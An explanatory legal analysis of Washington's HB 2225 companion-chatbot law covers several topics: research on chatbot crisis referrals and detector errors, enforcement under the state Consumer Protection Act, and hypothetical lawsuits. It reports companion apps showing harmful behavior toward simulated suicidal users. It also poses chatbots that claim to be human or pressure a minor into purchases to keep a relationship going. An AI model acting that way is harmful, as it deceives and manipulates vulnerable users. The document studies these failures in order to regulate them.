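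### What tests of chatbots have found

Companion apps may publish low numbers because they rarely refer anyone. Researchers from Singapore's media regulator and the research group FAR.AI ran 960 simulated conversations with Character.AI, Replika and four general chatbots (Liao, Lim et al., 2026, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*). An AI model played six suicidal characters, from teenagers to an elderly widow, for 20 turns per conversation. Crisis-referral coverage was 5.4% for the companion apps and 82.9% for the general chatbots.

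If those rates held for real users, 1,000 suicidal conversations would lead to a referral in about 54 cases on the companion apps and 829 on the general chatbots. The companion apps also averaged 15.1 instances of harmful behavior per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general chatbots. A parent who took a low referral count as a sign of safety would therefore choose the more dangerous product. The exact rates may not apply in Washington, since an AI model graded the conversations and the characters were written for Singapore, but the grading method and characters alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

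According to *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, three of four companion apps did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm in mid-2025. The report relies on the companies' own answers, which eSafety did not test. One of the three, Chub AI, did not check users' messages for self-harm at all. Another, Chai, also told eSafety that a substitute model offered self-harm resources. An app that behaved like Chub AI could truthfully report zero referrals, but in Washington from 2027, that zero would suggest that it had no working crisis protocol.

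Recognizing a crisis does not guarantee a referral. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout et al., 2026) scored 25 AI models against criteria written by clinicians. In 35.3% of conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it still missed at least one step that clinicians wanted for connecting the user with help.

A referral also does not guarantee a safe conversation. In the Singapore tests, Grok 4.3 recognized the crisis in 85% of conversations, yet 82.5% of its conversations contained five or more instances of harmful behavior.

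The number of referrals per person varies even more than the number of people referred. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. The chatbot suggested outside help in its first reply in 99.7% of the conversations.

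After the first referral, the chatbots differed in how long they kept suggesting help to users who refused it. Claude Opus 5.5 continued through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. At those rates, 1,000 such users would receive about 1,010 referrals from Claude and 10,940 from Gemini, including the first referral to each user. The gap between two companies' published counts could be smaller, because the researchers also counted suggestions to talk to a friend and tested the models without the automatic banners that an app might add.

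A higher number of referrals would not show better care. When the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in 0.7% of its replies, while GPT-5.6 Luna, which repeated referrals nearly as often, asked in 90.7%. The Claude models rarely repeated a referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply to a refusal.

Nepal and colleagues also compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the newer model stopped sooner in every pair. Persistence fell by about half in OpenAI's two pairs. An operator that upgrades its model could therefore report a large drop in referrals even if its users and detector stayed the same. Other updates could raise the count. For example, OpenAI has expanded ChatGPT's detection to include patterns that emerge across several conversations.

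### What detectors miss and what they flag by mistake

Detectors do best with plain statements. In a separate check, Glasner and colleagues tested Sona's detector on conversations that four clinical experts had labeled. It caught all 58 with active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged only 2 of 309 with no sign of risk. They excluded ambiguous cases, which are the hardest to classify, from this comparison.

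Even a detector this accurate could produce mostly false alarms. If it wrongly flagged the same share of the hypothetical million conversations, it would issue about 6,460 mistaken referrals and 1,500 correct ones. In practice, the share might well be lower, because ordinary chats, such as one about recipes, are easier to classify than test cases from a set built around crises.

The published count may understate distress among teenagers in particular, because it leaves out users whose hints go unnoticed. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the counseling service Crisis Text Line, reports that chatbots get worse at recognizing risk when users hint at it or reveal it gradually, as adolescents often do. In one study the review cites, chatbots responded inappropriately to indirect messages at least 20% of the time. Zuromski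 and colleagues found almost no research on how well detectors work inside consumer chatbots.

Some apparent false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic explained in a December 2025 post that its detector also looks for fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm and shows a banner with sources of help. A novelist could add to the referral count without being in distress. The operator may reasonably prefer to show the banner anyway, because a needless one barely inconveniences the novelist and some people describe their own feelings as fiction.

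An operator that counts only the referrals triggered by its safety detector can miss those the chatbot makes in its own replies. Across the 20,000 conversations in the Ash audit, clinicians confirmed 80 cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the product's dedicated safety detector had missed, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them.

### Whether the disclosure is worth having

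The disclosure creates a public record where very little exists now. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a search of public incident reports for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. After duplicates and composite stories were removed, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Such reports mostly come from lawsuits and news coverage of people who were physically harmed, so they show almost nothing about ordinary use.

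The disclosure also commits the operator to a protocol that outsiders can test. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), published to comply with California's law, says its chatbot Pi will direct users to local crisis resources when it detects suicidal or self-harm content. A researcher can send Pi scripted messages and check whether it gives those referrals, and a plaintiff may be able to use any mismatch with the protocol in court.

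In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Hanson argues that operators will struggle to publish accurate reports because their systems miss people who express suicidal thoughts indirectly. This is a weak objection to Washington's count, because an operator can correctly count the referrals it issued no matter how many people its detector missed.

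A more serious worry is that publishing counts alone may reward operators for making fewer referrals. If a newspaper ranked chatbots by referrals, the one with the most sensitive detector could rank worst, and its operator could improve its rank by raising the threshold for a referral. The law offers some protection because it requires operators to use "reasonable methods" to identify users at risk. But nobody outside the company can see where it set the threshold, so a change would be hard to notice.

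On balance, the disclosure is worth having, mainly for the protocol. A parent comparing two apps will learn more from what each company says it will do when a child mentions suicide than from its count of crisis referrals. An implausibly low count or a sudden change is a reason to ask questions, but the counts can't be used to rank companies.

### Figures that would allow comparison

An operator could make its count much more useful by adding a few figures:

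- The number of conversations and users that year, so that readers can calculate rates. In the first invented case, 11,335 referrals would become 11.3 per 1,000 conversations.
- The numbers of people and conversations behind the referrals, as in the sample disclosure above.
- The shares of missed crises and false alarms, estimated from a random sample that includes conversations the system did not flag.
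- The number of referrals to users the operator knows are minors.
- How often users clicked on or called the suggested service. Zuromski and colleagues note that only the companies have this information.
- The result of a test that every company runs in the same way. One candidate is VERA-MH, an open-source test whose ratings Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, compared with those of clinicians.

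The third item would help most but take the most work. In the Ash sample, the AI reviewer flagged 11 conversations, including all six that clinicians confirmed. But with only six real cases, the true detection rate could have been as low as 54%. In a general chatbot where 0.15% of conversations involve suicidal thoughts, reviewers would have to read about 67,000 randomly chosen conversations to find 100 real cases. An operator would do better to review a larger share of the suspicious conversations and a smaller share of the rest, then weight the results accordingly.

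Figures on what happened to people afterwards would be even harder to get. Sona's clinicians typically tried to contact users within minutes of an alert, but in the second group they reached only 73 of the 172 people who triggered one.

Some companies may not have error rates to publish. When eSafety asked the four companion apps for theirs, Chub AI had none, Nomi had stopped recording some of them and Chai answered only "high", "medium" or "low". Character.AI gave no single error rate but said it measures precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that the system catches), so it could presumably publish both.

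Before AB 1988, California had already tried to make operators count the crises they detect. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version of the state's companion chatbot law would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. Independent auditors would have checked their compliance.

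## Who can enforce the law

Both the Attorney General and private plaintiffs can enforce HB 2225. Under section 6 of the bill, the rules on investigations, lawsuits and penalties all come from Washington's Consumer Protection Act (CPA).

The Washington State Legislature declared that the practices the law covers are "matters vitally affecting the public interest", so private plaintiffs don't have to prove that they are. The law makes any violation an unfair or deceptive act, so nobody has to show that a missing notice deceived a user. It also makes a violation an unfair method of competition. A company that complies might rely on that provision to sue a rival that took its customers by breaking the law.

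The second sentence also describes a violation as "not reasonable in relation to the development and preservation of business", which blocks a defense. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 19.86 RCW* (2023), the full text of the CPA, courts should not read the act to prohibit practices that are reasonable in that sense. Without the phrase, an operator could have argued that keeping lonely teenagers talking was a reasonable way to develop its business.

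A private plaintiff must have suffered an injury to business or property to sue. *Washington lawmakers move forward with guardrails on AI detection, chatbots* (Sanford, 2026) overstates this right by saying that anyone can sue "if they feel a company isn't compliant". The Attorney General does not need to find an injured customer. This difference matters most for the annual disclosure. Hardly anyone loses money because a referral count is missing, so the Attorney General will probably be the only enforcer with a realistic case.

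### How the Attorney General investigates

The Attorney General can investigate an operator before deciding whether to sue. The main tool is a civil investigative demand, which requires the recipient to hand over documents, answer written questions or testify. Under *RCW 19.86.110*, the Attorney General needs only to believe that the recipient may have material relevant to a possible violation. A judge must approve the demand in advance only if it forbids the recipient to reveal that it exists.

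The Attorney General's power to demand records could expose much of what the annual disclosure leaves out. The office could demand the referral log, the history of changes to the detector's threshold and the internal messages explaining those changes. It can also send demands to other companies that hold relevant material, such as the supplier of the underlying model.

The demand must identify the law under investigation and describe the documents with reasonable specificity, and it cannot require privileged material such as confidential legal advice. An operator that receives a demand can ask a court to narrow it or set it aside, but must do so within twenty days of receiving it, or before the answers are due if that is sooner.

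The Attorney General's office must generally keep the answers confidential, but it can use them in court, with a judge's approval if they contain trade secrets. It can also share documents with federal and other states' officials who enforce consumer protection law, if they agree to the same confidentiality. Operators should therefore assume that California, for example, may see their answers.

### Injunctions, refunds and penalties

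If the Attorney General sues, Washington's *RCW 19.86.080* allows a court to order the operator to stop the violation and return any money or property it acquired through the violation. A paid companion app might have to refund subscriptions. A free app may have taken nothing that a court could order returned, and a refund would not compensate a teenager for distress.

In such a case, the CPA treats an operator outside Washington as having accepted the jurisdiction of the state's courts if its violation affects people in the state and it has been personally served. The court may order the losing side, including the state, to pay the winner's costs and attorney's fees.

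The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.86.140*, last amended in 2024, sets the civil penalties:

- up to $7,500 for each unfair or deceptive act;
- an enhanced penalty of $5,000 for unlawful practices that target or affect people based on characteristics such as age or mental disability;
- up to $125,000 for violating an injunction.

The enhanced penalty fits HB 2225's duties toward minors well, because those duties depend on the user's age. It fits less well when a software fault removes the notices for everyone, since an operator could argue that the effect on minors had nothing to do with their age.

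The size of a penalty will depend heavily on how a court counts violations, and the CPA contains no counting rule. Take an invented app that fails to show three hourly notices to each of 200 Washington users it knows are minors. The maximum could be any of these:

| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum at $7,500 each | With $5,000 added to each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The fault in the app | 1 | $7,500 | $12,500 |
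| Each minor affected | 200 | $1.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Each missed notice | 600 | $4.5 million | $7.5 million |

The Attorney General has a good argument for the 600 violations in the last row, because HB 2225 requires a separate notice every hour. The operator can reply that one programming mistake should not be counted as 600 violations. Even if the court counts all 600, it can set the ordinary penalty below $7,500 for each.

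It is also unclear whether the $5,000 applies to every violation. The ordinary penalty applies "for each violation", but the sentence on the enhanced penalty lacks those words. If the enhancement applies only once, the maximum in the last row falls from $7.5 million to $4,505,000.

These amounts may change soon after HB 2225 takes effect. Legislators raised the ordinary penalty in 2021 after finding that it had not increased since 1970. They also told the Attorney General's office to report every five years on whether the maximums still deter violations and keep up with inflation. The next report is due by December 1, 2027.

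### No warning before a lawsuit

HB 2225 does not give companies a cure period, which is time to fix a violation after a warning and avoid a lawsuit. An operator that does not comply on January 1, 2027 could be sued over its conduct that day. Private plaintiffs can sue without first complaining to the state or waiting for the Attorney General to decline the case.

*RCW 19.86.095* (Washington State Legislature, 2024) requires a plaintiff who seeks an injunction under the CPA to serve the Attorney General with a copy of the complaint. This does not give the operator extra time, and the plaintiff does not need the Attorney General's permission to continue. A plaintiff who seeks only damages does not have this duty when filing the case. On appeal, a party that raises an issue about the CPA must send the Attorney General its brief.

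An operator's best chance of resolving a violation without a trial is an assurance of discontinuance, a written promise to the Attorney General to stop a practice. The Attorney General may accept or reject it, and a court must approve it. The promise is not an admission, but breaking it is prima facie evidence of a violation, which is enough to prove the violation unless the operator rebuts it. The CPA's section on these promises does not stop private plaintiffs from suing over the same conduct.

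The Attorney General's cases can also help private plaintiffs. If the state wins a final judgment that an operator violated the CPA, private plaintiffs can use it as prima facie evidence on the issues the court decided. While the state's case is pending, the four-year time limit for private damages claims about the same matter pauses. A court-approved settlement without a finding of illegality does not have the same value as evidence. An operator with many Washington users would therefore have a strong reason to settle with the Attorney General, even if it could easily afford the penalty.

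HB 2225 does not authorize any agency to write rules, so no agency can use it to issue a binding definition of "crisis referral notification" or of what it means for an operator to "know" a user's age. Courts will have to settle these questions case by case. The CPA requires them to interpret its provisions liberally and to take guidance from federal court decisions and Federal Trade Commission orders on similar laws. The Attorney General can explain how the office reads HB 2225, but a judge could disagree.

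One hint of that reading comes from a House hearing on February 20, 2026. According to Citizen Portal's *Washington committee hears experts and students on bill to regulate AI* (2026), a member of the Attorney General's staff said that an operator "knows" a user is a minor if, for example, the user says so. AI writes Citizen Portal's summaries, so an operator should check the official record before relying on this.

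### The dispute over private lawsuits

Technology companies objected to the bill allowing private lawsuits under the CPA. At a House hearing in January, Amy Harris of the Washington Technology Industry Association warned of "sweeping liability", as the Washington State Standard's *How Washington state lawmakers want to regulate AI* reported. She argued that the bill could reduce access to helpful tools without making people meaningfully safer. Beau Perschbacher, an adviser to the governor, told the same committee that the bill would put Washington "at the forefront" of regulating companion chatbots.

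On January 23, Representative Barnard, the committee's ranking minority member, proposed an amendment that would have let only the Attorney General enforce the bill. According to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances AI "companion chatbot" substitute after rejecting private-rights amendment* (2026), another AI-written summary, Barnard argued that many low-merit private lawsuits could burden the courts, and that the Attorney General's office could still hold companies accountable. The committee rejected the amendment by voice vote.

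Barnard's concern is most persuasive where the law is vague. A plaintiff's lawyer could write a plausible complaint against many chatbot companies by alleging that their precautions were not "reasonable". A company that expected to win might still settle, because defending the case could cost more. The Attorney General has less reason to bring doubtful cases, and a single enforcer could give companies a more consistent idea of what the law requires.

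The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, made a related argument about the Senate's version of the bill. CCIA (2026) warned that unclear standards and the risk of frivolous lawsuits might lead companies to cut off minors, even from useful services, and might lead some to stop offering chatbots in Washington altogether. It expected smaller companies to suffer most. Reason Foundation wanted objective requirements that could be tested against concrete product features.

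Barnard's amendment would have solved only part of this problem. CCIA also objected to civil penalties based on ambiguous standards, and the Attorney General could still have sought those penalties. Clearer duties would have helped companies in cases brought by either private plaintiffs or the Attorney General.

Legislators removed two phrases that CCIA had criticized, the "reasonable person" test for notices and "personal or emotion-based questions" in the definition, but each change made the law stricter or broader. They left the list of manipulative techniques open-ended, which CCIA had opposed.

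Some of the industry's opposition had softened by the February hearing. According to Citizen Portal, Rose Feliciano of TechNet, another technology trade group, said the group would not oppose the bill but its members were still concerned about private lawsuits. In March, CCIA's Aodhan Downey told Sanford that the bill could expose developers to "additional liability that they probably aren't comfortable with".

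Supporters of private lawsuits argued that the state could not enforce the law alone. In *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, Pincus, who runs a privacy newsletter, urged the committee to reject Barnard's amendment because unscrupulous companies would ignore the law if they thought they could get away with it. Pincus added that private lawsuits were especially important because the Attorney General's budget was limited. Pincus also wrote that Katy Ruckle, the state's chief privacy officer, who presented *AI Companion Chatbots Under Review* (2025), had stressed the importance of these lawsuits.

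Even a well-funded Attorney General's office has to choose its cases. Senator Wellman, who sponsored the Senate bill, said parents should be able to act when a case is too small for the office to litigate, Government Technology reported. Representative Callan, the House sponsor, said the office faces a higher barrier to stepping in than an individual does.

The Attorney General's office also supported letting people sue under the law. Nick Fielden, an analyst there, told a Senate committee in January that people should be able to protect their rights in court without waiting for the office to act. His testimony is strong support for private lawsuits because he was arguing against giving his own office sole control of enforcement.

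The office took a different position on House Bill 2157, a proposal about discrimination by AI systems. It preferred to be that bill's only enforcer, according to the Washington State Standard. Representative Ryu, the bill's sponsor, said the state could not afford this and instead proposed private lawsuits that could win court orders but not damages. The same compromise in HB 2225 would have let individuals stop violations while removing much of the financial incentive to sue.

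Cost is a good reason not to rely on the Attorney General alone. If the Attorney General were the only enforcer, the state would have to pay for every investigation, and a busy or uninterested office could leave the law unenforced. Private lawsuits shift some of that cost to plaintiffs' lawyers and to operators that lose. The Washington State Legislature's *Committee Documents* (2026) includes a fiscal note, the official estimate of what the bill would cost the state, in the file for the committee's January 23 meeting.

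Both sides probably overestimated the effect of private lawsuits. Many of the parents Wellman wanted to help may be unable to sue under the CPA, because it requires an injury to business or property, and a child's emotional distress doesn't qualify. The same requirement should stop many of the low-merit lawsuits that Barnard feared. HB 2225 also sets no fixed payment per violation, so a plaintiff with a small loss can recover only a small amount in damages. Some small cases could still be worth bringing if the plaintiff might recover attorney's fees.

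## Proving a private claim

Someone who sues over a violation of HB 2225 will have to prove the same five elements as any other private plaintiff under the CPA. They come from a 1986 case, *Hangman Ridge Training Stables v. Safeco Title Insurance*, and the Washington Supreme Court's *Montes v. Sparc Group LLC* restated them in April 2026:

1. an unfair or deceptive act or practice;
2. in trade or commerce;
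3. affecting the public interest;
4. an injury to the plaintiff's business or property;
5. a causal link between the act and the injury.

A plaintiff must prove all of these elements to win. Proving a violation of HB 2225 establishes the first three. Section 6 makes every violation an unfair or deceptive act "in trade or commerce", which satisfies the first two. A hobbyist who gives a chatbot away therefore can't easily argue that no trade or commerce was involved.

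RCW 19.86.093 lists several ways to prove the public interest element. The plaintiff can show that the defendant violated a statute that incorporates the CPA or one that declares a public interest, and HB 2225 does both. The plaintiff can instead show that the practice injured other people or could injure them.

The plaintiff still has to prove injury and causation, because section 6 mentions neither. The section's two sentences are standard wording that the Washington State Legislature also used in *RCW 48.102.180*, a 2009 provision on life settlements (sales of life insurance policies to investors). A plaintiff would have trouble arguing that legislators meant to waive injury and causation when they reused wording that leaves both requirements in place.

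### Who can sue

Washington's *RCW 19.86.090* gives the right to sue only to people whose "business or property" a violation has injured. The law firm BakerHostetler's summary on Mondaq mistakenly places this right in RCW 19.86.093, which only explains how to prove the public-interest element. Because section .093 refers to injuries to "other persons", a plaintiff who read only that section might think that harm to other users was enough to sue.

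Even a plaintiff who wants only an injunction must have suffered an injury to their own business or property, but the plaintiff doesn't have to be a customer. In the Washington Supreme Court's *Panag v. Farmers Insurance Company of Washington* (2009), two drivers sued over misleading collection notices that a debt collector had sent them on behalf of other drivers' insurers. The court let both sue, although neither had bought anything from the collector. A parent whose card paid for a child's companion app could probably sue, even if the parent never opened the app.

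### Proving the violation

Some of HB 2225's duties are fixed, so the operator either met them or did not. Others require only "reasonable measures" or "reasonable methods". The two kinds call for different evidence:

| Duty | Standard | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Give the notice at the start and every three hours, or every hour for minors | Fixed | Time-stamped chat logs, display records, old versions of the app |
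| Maintain and follow a crisis protocol | Fixed | The published protocol, the referral log, chats in which the detector fired |
| Publish the protocol and the yearly count | Fixed | Dated copies of the website and app |
| Keep the chatbot from claiming to be human | Reasonable measures | Chat logs, the model's instructions, test results |
| Protect minors from sexual content and manipulation | Reasonable measures | Sign-up records showing age, design documents, complaints |
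| Identify suicidal statements and block self-harm instructions | Reasonable methods and measures | Error rates, changes to the detector's threshold, staff warnings |

Missing notices should be the easiest violation to prove. If the log shows four hours of steady conversation and no second notice, the operator has little defense. But a downloaded transcript may not be enough on its own, because many apps would show the notice as a banner, which the transcript might leave out. A screen recording or a record of what the app displayed is better proof.

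Even the fixed duties leave some room for dispute. The notice must be "clear and conspicuous", so an operator that showed it in tiny gray type may have to defend the design. The timing can also be unclear, because the law requires notices during "continued interaction" for adults but "continuous interaction" for minors. An operator would probably gain little by arguing that a teenager who stopped for dinner was no longer interacting continuously, because the teenager's next message would then begin a new interaction, which also requires a notice.

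Where a duty requires only reasonable measures, a plaintiff could show that the operator's precautions were inadequate with evidence of the same failure in many chats, warnings from staff, or the lack of a cheap and obvious safeguard. The best evidence may be the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives its model. If the operator uses this prompt to instruct the chatbot to act hurt when a user leaves, and uses it with known minors, it will struggle to claim that it took reasonable measures to prevent that behavior.

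A missed crisis could fall under either standard. If the detector never recognized a user's suicidal message, the case depends on whether the operator's detection methods were reasonable. If the detector recognized the message but no referral followed, the operator seems not to have followed its protocol, which makes the plaintiff's case simpler. A log of detections with no hotline numbers is strong evidence of a violation if the operator's published protocol commits it to giving a number after every detection.

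Before suing, a plaintiff will usually have only their own chats and whatever the operator has published. They normally get the operator's prompt, test results and staff warnings in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. A judge can dismiss the case before then if the complaint describes no injury to business or property. Some plaintiffs with good reason to suspect a violation may therefore never see the documents that would prove it.

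A plaintiff who can't prove a violation of HB 2225, perhaps because the court decides that the product is not a companion chatbot, can still argue that the operator's conduct was deceptive under the CPA's general rules. Conduct is deceptive if it could deceive a substantial portion of the public, even if the operator didn't mean to deceive anyone. In *Panag*, the court said that even accurate information can be deceptive if it leaves a false impression. In *Young v. Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A.* (2020), the Washington Supreme Court held that a false statement about a product doesn't have to concern anything important. A chatbot that tells customers it is human would be a good candidate for such a claim. The plaintiff would have to prove the public-interest element separately, but that should be fairly easy because the chatbot has other users.

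### Losses that count as an injury

An injury to business or property can be very small. Rajvir Panag never paid the $6,442.53 that the collector demanded, but she said she had spent money on postage, parking, driving and a lawyer to find out whether she owed it. The court held that such expenses were enough, though she still had to prove she had incurred them separately from her car accident claim. It also held that lost business profits were enough for the other driver, Michael Stephens, who said he had lost them by taking time away from his landscaping business to deal with the notices.

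The same reasoning could help some chatbot users. Suppose an app never tells a man that the woman he is messaging is a chatbot, and he pays an investigator $200 to find out whether she is real. He spent that money to clear up a deception, much as Panag did. The cost of hiring a lawyer to bring the CPA case itself doesn't count. A parent who buys monitoring software in case the next app is worse has a weaker claim, because the court distinguished completed harm from the cost of guarding against future harm.

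Subscription fees and in-app purchases are the most obvious losses. Until 2026, a plaintiff could have relied on *Panag*, which quoted a sentence treating "a payment of money wrongfully induced" as an injury to property. After *Montes*, the plaintiff will also have to address what the user received in return.

Distress, embarrassment and inconvenience do not count as injury to "business or property", however severe they are, and neither does bodily injury. In *Ambach v. French* (2009), the Washington Supreme Court extended this exclusion to money a person loses because of a bodily injury. Teresa Ambach had shoulder surgery, developed a staph infection and needed further operations. She argued that the extra cost of surgery, compared with more conservative treatment, was an economic loss. The court rejected her claim because the surgery she had paid for also caused her personal injury. In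 a footnote, it called her argument an attempt to get "backdoor access" to personal injury compensation.

If a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, *Ambach* will probably rule out a CPA claim for hospital bills, therapy and a parent's lost wages. The family may still have a personal injury claim under other law.

It is less clear whether the family could recover the subscription fee. An operator could argue that the fee is like the price of Ambach's surgery, a payment for a service that also caused a personal injury. But the court discussed an earlier case in which a woman broke her ankle in softball shoes that were dangerous for the sport. She could not recover her medical expenses under the CPA, but the court expressly left open whether she could have recovered the price of the shoes. A subscription to a dangerous chatbot resembles the shoes at least as much as it resembles the surgery.

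Later cases help the family somewhat. In *Williams v. Lifestyle Lift* (2013), a patient sued over a facelift that the sellers had marketed as minimally invasive. According to Smith Freed, a law firm, the surgery left her with a numb cheek and deformed earlobes, and the trial judge dismissed her CPA claim as essentially a personal injury claim. The Court of Appeals disagreed, because she had received a more invasive procedure than the sellers had advertised, and that counted as a loss even though she was also physically injured.

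In *Peoples v. United Services Automobile Association* (2019), the Washington Supreme Court let policyholders bring CPA claims against insurers that allegedly refused to cover their medical bills. According to Lewis Brisbois' *Washington Supreme Court Expands Scope of Consumer Protection Act*, insurers had previously used *Ambach* to get such claims dismissed. *Peoples* is less helpful to a chatbot user because the insurers were accused of withholding money, not of causing the injuries. *Ambach* is the closer precedent when the plaintiff blames the chatbot for the injury itself.

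### The 2026 decision on disappointed buyers

In *Montes*, the Washington Supreme Court made it harder to treat a purchase as an injury. Shawnna Montes bought leggings online for $6. The website showed a crossed-out price of $12.50, but the retailer had offered them at that price for only one day in the previous six months. Montes said she would not have bought them if she had known. For purposes of its motion to dismiss, the retailer let the court assume deception and causation, so the only question was whether she had suffered an injury.

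Six of the nine justices held that the buyer had not suffered a cognizable injury under the CPA (Lally, 2026, *Deceptive discounts are not a cognizable CPA injury*). She had received and kept the leggings she wanted at the price she agreed to pay, and she did not allege that they were worth less than $6. The court required an "objective economic loss" and held that disappointed expectations are not one.

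The Washington Supreme Court majority repeated that a loss can be minimal, temporary or difficult to quantify precisely, as long as it is economic. Morgan Lewis' *Washington State Supreme Court Clarifies Injury Plaintiffs Must Show* (2026) is therefore a little too strict in describing the decision as requiring a "quantifiable economic injury". The dissent, not the majority, described the new rule as covering only quantifiable losses.

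The dissent would have let Montes sue because deception led her to spend money she would otherwise have kept. It noted that Oregon's Supreme Court accepted this theory in 2023. California law also differs from Washington's, according to *Washington Supreme Court rejects private standing for discount misrepresentations* (2026). A subscriber may therefore find it easier to prove a loss under the general consumer laws of Oregon or California.

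Operators will probably use *Montes* against nearly every claim for a subscription fee, because the subscriber paid for a chatbot and got a working one. HB 2225 doesn't defeat that defense just by making the operator's conduct unlawful. The *Montes* majority relied on a New Jersey case against the same retailer, in which buyers lost even though the retailer's alleged practices violated a specific regulation against false discounts.

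The narrowest of several possible answers for plaintiffs is that the court was discussing "fungible" (interchangeable) goods and false price histories. An AI companion that has learned a user's habits over a year is hardly interchangeable with another, but that difference alone does not show that the user lost money.

A plaintiff has a better argument if the chatbot was objectively different from what the operator advertised, or worth less. The majority accepted that such a difference can cause an economic loss and used the facelift in *Williams* as its example. A user who paid to talk to a real person and got a chatbot has a strong argument. So does a parent who paid for an app because it advertised human crisis reviewers, if there were none.

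Whether a missing safeguard makes a product worth less is harder to decide when the operator never advertised the safeguard. Because HB 2225 provides that an operator "may not make available or deploy" a companion chatbot without a crisis protocol, a subscriber could argue that a service the company had no right to offer is worth less than a lawful one. The operator would reply that the conversations were just as enjoyable, and that the New Jersey buyers lost even though their retailer was also allegedly breaking the rules. The operator's argument is probably stronger, unless the plaintiff can show with market evidence that people pay less for chatbots without a protocol.

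Plaintiffs might also argue that an operator's violations inflated demand and allowed it to charge everyone more. The majority rejected Montes's version of this theory because she had conceded that the leggings were worth roughly what she paid. A subscriber who makes no such concession may still be able to argue it, but would probably need an economist to prove it.

Asking for a refund should help in any of these cases. The majority noted that Montes had not tried to return the leggings. A user has a clearer loss if they cancel as soon as they learn of the violation and the operator refuses a refund than if they keep using the app.

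### Proving that the violation caused the loss

The leading case on causation is the Washington Supreme Court's *Indoor Billboard/Washington, Inc. v. Integra Telecom of Washington, Inc.* (2007). A telephone company charged its business customers $4.21 per line each month under the name of a federally regulated fee, although the charge was its own. An executive at Indoor Billboard, one of the customers, was suspicious of the charge and asked about it, but paid because he did not want to start the relationship "on a sour note".

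The plaintiff has to prove that the injury would not have happened "but for" the unfair or deceptive practice. Indoor Billboard, a telephone customer, argued that paying the bill was enough to prove causation, while the telephone company argued that the customer had to show it relied on the charge's misleading name. The court rejected both positions. It treated payment as evidence of causation but not as proof by itself, and sent the case back for trial because a jury could have decided it either way.

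The court also rejected the defense that customers can't recover money they paid voluntarily and with knowledge of the facts. A chatbot subscriber who keeps paying after learning of a violation therefore doesn't automatically lose, but it is harder to show that the violation caused those later payments.

*Young* shows that a plaintiff can prove deception and still lose. Duane Young paid about $36,000 for a Toyota truck that the company had wrongly advertised as having an outside temperature display on the mirror. Installing the display would have cost Toyota about $10. Young testified that the advertised display had induced him to buy the truck, but the trial judge did not believe him and gave seven reasons. The Washington Supreme Court agreed with Young that Toyota's advertising was deceptive but ruled against him because he had not proved that it caused him any injury.

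Many violations of HB 2225 will be omissions, such as a missing notice. The plaintiff will then have to prove what they would have done if the notice had appeared. Chat logs may hurt their case, since a user who typed "I know you're just an AI" in the second week will struggle to persuade a jury that a notice would have changed anything. Someone who canceled within an hour of learning that the chatbot was an AI would be much more convincing.

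The loss must also result from the operator's particular violation. In *Panag*, the court discussed a Hawaii case in which people had paid an unregistered debt collector. The collector's failure to register was unlawful, but it had not caused them to pay. An operator could make the same argument against a subscriber who sues over a missing annual disclosure but never looked for it.

### Four invented plaintiffs

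The first plaintiff pays $15 a month for a year, or $180, for an AI companion app that never shows her the required notices. She can prove the violation from the operator's records, probably without much argument. Injury is her weakest element. She knew the companion was an AI, used it all year and enjoyed it, so under *Montes* she got what she paid for. Causation is almost as weak. If she paid before her first conversation, a notice missing from that conversation can't have caused the first payment, so she could claim at most the eleven renewals.

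Her case would be much stronger if the app had hidden that its companions were AI and the chatbot had told her it was a nurse in Spokane. She would then have paid for a human companion and received something objectively different. She would still have to persuade the jury that she had believed the chatbot.

The second plaintiff is a 15-year-old who entered his real birth date when he signed up. His companion tells him it will have to leave unless he sends it roses, and he buys ten at $5 each. HB 2225 prohibits asking minors for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". Causation is his strongest element, because the log shows a purchase after each request. The violation doesn't have to be the only cause, so it would not matter much that he also liked the companion.

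The operator would cite *Montes* to argue that the user wanted ten digital roses and received them. The user has a good reply, which is that he was sold the continuation of the relationship, and if the chatbot would have kept talking to him anyway, he paid $50 for nothing. A court could still disagree, since no court has applied *Montes* to purchases like these.

The violation is probably his weakest element. The operator clearly knew his age, but the law only required it to take reasonable measures against such requests. If it had trained and tested the chatbot to avoid them and the chatbot still made this one, the operator may win. If its product team had designed the requests to increase sales, he should be able to prove the violation easily once he obtains the design documents. If the money was his mother's, she should claim it, because the loss is hers.

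The third plaintiff uses a free app. He repeatedly tells the chatbot that he wants to kill himself, and it never refers him to a hotline. He later pays for therapy and misses two weeks of work. He may have the clearest evidence of a serious violation, especially if the operator had no crisis protocol at all, but he has the weakest CPA claim of the four. He paid the operator nothing, his distress doesn't count as injury, and *Ambach* probably excludes both the therapy and the lost wages. This weakness on injury would probably end the case before he saw any of the operator's documents. He could not get an injunction requiring a protocol either. His realistic options are to complain to the Attorney General or bring a personal injury suit under other law.

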